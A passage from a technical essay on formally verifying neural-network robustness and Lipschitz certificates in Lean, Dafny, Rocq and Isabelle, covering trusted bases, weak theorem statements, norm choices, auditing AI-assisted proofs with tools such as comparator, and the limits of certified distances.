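The second theorem does not contain `sorry` itself. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor therefore marks it with the blue double check mark for a finished proof, and only the axiom listing shows the gap. Basu and colleagues report that their twelve theorems type-check without `sorry`. Goujon's statement that the proof uses only the standard axioms is stronger, because it also rules out any axioms the author added.

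A theorem's hypotheses appear in its statement, not in its axiom listing. The original `Net.lipschitz` takes the fact about ReLU as its hypothesis `hrelu`, so its axiom listing is clean even if nobody proves that fact.

Native evaluation adds another kind of axiom: the tactic `decide +native` compiles a yes-or-no test to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. This could check a norm bound for a large weight matrix much faster than the kernel can. But the trusted base then includes the compiler and any faster code it has been told to substitute for library functions. If a substitute ever gives a different answer from the original definition, Lean can prove a false theorem.

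Since version 4.29, each native computation adds its own axiom with `_native` in its name, so the listing shows how many native computations there are. In a December 2025 discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Henrik Böving defended the feature for people who run their own decision procedure and let nobody else inject code into it. Kim Morrison pointed out that Mathlib does not allow the feature. Lean's external proof checkers cannot recheck a native computation because they have no access to the compiler.

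### Programs and weights outside the proof

The Dafny proof covers all weights, so nobody has to translate a trained network into a logical formula. But the program can only certify the numbers it receives. If the training software rounds weights to three decimals on export, a layer whose only weight is 0.0004 reaches the program as 0. The program then computes a Lipschitz bound of 0, which is correct for the rounded network but too low for the original. Certified distances also apply to inputs after preprocessing. If software divides every pixel value by 0.31 before the first layer, a certified distance of 0.3 at that layer corresponds to only 0.093 in the original image.

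Murray's certifier is less directly connected to its proof. The Rocq theorems cover the mathematical checks, and a person has to compare those checks with the Python code. Murray tested the part that computes margin bounds in exact arithmetic against the verified Dafny certifier, and their outputs matched exactly on the three image networks. Murray relied on careful auditing for the rounding corrections because no verified program exists to compare them with. The certifier also rejected every known counterexample, but this does not show that it would reject an unknown one. Generating the program automatically from the Rocq development would remove the need to compare the checks and the code by hand, and Murray leaves this to future work.

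Brucker and Stell's importer creates Isabelle definitions of a network from files saved by TensorFlow.js, a version of TensorFlow for web browsers. It decodes the network's structure from a text file and the weights and biases from a binary file. Isabelle's kernel checks every theorem about these definitions, but it cannot check whether the importer decoded the files correctly. The Lipschitz lemmas use a different version of the network, whose vector types include the vector's size. To apply them to an imported network, a user needs a proof that the two versions compute the same function.

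George and colleagues designed TorchLean to address mismatches between the model that is verified and the model that runs. In the usual workflow, an exporter converts a PyTorch model to a common file format, and a verifier reads that file. Some exporters record only the operations from one run, so they can miss a branch that the model takes on other inputs. Small differences introduced by the conversion, such as a different convention for padding image borders, can also go undetected. George and colleagues point out that a certificate for the wrong convention is still valid, but for a different computation. TorchLean's proofs still don't cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

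### Correct theorems that are too weak

A kernel accepts a weak theorem as readily as a strong one. One way to test a statement is to look for a network that satisfies it but that nobody would want to certify. Take this one:

```lean
theorem exists_bound {m n : ℕ} (N : Net m n) :
    ∃ K, LipschitzWith K N.eval
```

Brucker and Stell's lemma for whole networks guarantees that a Lipschitz constant $K$ exists but does not give its value. Every ReLU network has such a constant, even one that multiplies its input by a million, where a margin of 3 can vanish within a distance of 0.000003. `Net.lipschitz` replaces the unknown $K$ with `N.bound`.

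The next statement contains a number, but as a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem margin_stays_positive {n : ℕ} (m : V n → ℝ) (x y : V n)
    (hL : LipschitzWith 10 m) (hd : dist x y ≤ 0.3)
    (hm : 3 < m x) : 0 < m y
```

This theorem correctly states the margin test for one competing class. If $m(z) = 100\,z_1$, the margin is 4 at a point with $z_1 = 0.04$, yet a step of 0.05 can make it negative. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the assumption `hL` is false for this margin. But the theorem gives no guarantee to an engineer who measured the 10 and never proved `hL`. The error formula of Basu and colleagues has the same weakness when they use measured ratios as its growth factors.

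Dafny's `Certify` also assumes that its table of margin bounds is valid. If an engineer retrains the network but keeps the old table, the program may return "true" for predictions that are not robust, without violating its contract.

The choice of norm can hide in a single character. In Lean, `![x, x]` is a pair with the maximum norm and `!₂[x, x]` is a pair with the Euclidean norm:

```lean
LipschitzWith 1 (fun x : ℝ => ![x, x])    -- true
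LipschitzWith 1 (fun x : ℝ => !₂[x, x])   -- false
```

This map is a smaller version of the layer that copies its input to 100 units, and has Euclidean Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$. Running a library on such a map is a quick way to find out which norm the library uses.

The definition of a network can also be too narrow. In the Dafny development, a network is a list of matrices without biases, so the following lemma is true:

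```dafny
lemma ZeroGoesToZero(N: NeuralNet, x: Vector)
  requires IsInput(x, N)
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |x| ==> x[i] == 0.0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |ApplyNN(N, x)|
    ==> ApplyNN(N, x)[k] == 0.0
```

The certifier's contract does not cover most trained networks with biases, because they give a black image nonzero scores, which the contract's assumptions rule out. The certifier's bounds would still be valid for these networks in exact arithmetic, but that argument is on paper and not in Dafny.

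A user could stay within the contract by adding an input that is always 1, storing the biases as an extra column of each matrix, and adding a unit that passes the 1 to the next layer. This loosens the bounds. If a layer has 128 biases of 0.1, the extra column has length $\sqrt{1.28 + 1} \approx 1.51$, and the spectral norm is at least that large. Eight such layers contribute a factor of at least 27 to the product bound, however small the weights are.

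### Auditing proofs written with AI help

Murray, like Goujon, had help from AI, using Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the project, including for the Rocq proofs. The kernel checks every proof step whatever its origin, but people still have to check the definitions, the axioms and the final statements.

If someone writes `min (x i) 0` instead of `max (x i) 0` in the Lean definition of ReLU, the function keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero. It also has Lipschitz constant 1, so the proof of the product bound still works. The bound happens to be valid for the real network here, but the theorem is about a different network. An auditor could catch the mistake by trying to prove simple facts about `relu`, such as that it sends −1 to 0 and 2 to 2.

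Murray audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements in this way. Goujon makes the audit easier for others by naming what a reader has to trust, which is the definition of the network class and the statements of two theorems. A separate file prints the axioms. A reader can check all of this without following the long construction with rotations and projections.

AI also wrote Murray's Python certifier. Rocq would reject an incorrect proof written by the AI, but no kernel checks the Python code, so a mistake there could reach users unless testing or auditing caught it.

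The Lean Language Reference recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, which could change how Lean interprets a theorem statement or add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. `lean4checker` guards against the simpler tricks by rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel.

Jason Rute argued in the Zulip Chat Archive (May 2025) for a tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted reference statement without relying on `#print axioms`, which is user-interface code and may have bugs. Lean now has such a tool, called `comparator`. A person writes a challenge file with the definitions and the theorem, leaving the proof as `sorry`. The tool builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, where malicious code can do no damage. It checks that the statement and all the definitions behind it match the challenge exactly,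 that the kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. With the `--paranoid` option, several independently written kernels must accept the proof.

For the product bound, the challenge file would need only the definitions in the earlier sketch and one theorem statement, about 20 lines. The proof could be of any length and come from any source. But if the challenge contained the `min` mistake, a proof would have to match the mistaken statement to pass `comparator`.

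### Limits of the robustness property

Even a complete proof for the running network would not show that its answers are right. In exact arithmetic, Murray's certifier accepts wrong answers for 1,017 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. On the HIGGS particle data, it certifies wrong answers for about 101,000 of 500,000 cases. About 24 percent of the certified answers there are wrong, only slightly less than the 28 percent for all the network's answers.

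The certified distances are also small compared with everyday changes to an image. Raising every colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level, out of the usual 256, changes 3,072 numbers by 1/255 each. This is a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 0.217$, more than the certified 0.141. For MNIST, a distance of 0.3 covers a uniform change of two levels but not three. The certificate does not cover larger changes, which may or may not alter the prediction.

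Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look. If a vertical white stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels high on a black background moves one pixel to the right, most people would hardly notice. But 40 pixels switch between black and white, so the distance between the two images is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, which is 21 times the certified distance for MNIST.

Conversely, a change in the predicted class within the allowed distance isn't always a fault, although the formal definition counts every such change as a failure. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues point out in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that a domain expert may not regard every violation a verifier finds as a real one. For instance, changing the answer may be reasonable if a perturbed digit has become ambiguous.

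For data other than images, the meaning of distance depends on the units. Murray rescaled each of the 28 HIGGS features to have standard deviation 1 on the training data, and the certified distance of 0.1 is in those units. Rescaling a feature differently would change which particle collisions count as close, and therefore what the certificate covers.

Hardware can also depart from the arithmetic that a theorem assumes. Murray's theorem requires every operation to round to the nearest floating-point number. Murray tested whether the software in the experiments does so, but an operation on two float32 numbers has about $2^{64}$ possible inputs, too many to test them all. The theory also leaves out fused operators, which combine several calculations into one, and reduced-precision accelerators. Residual connections add rounding that the current bounds omit, although Murray expects that one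 extra term would account for it.
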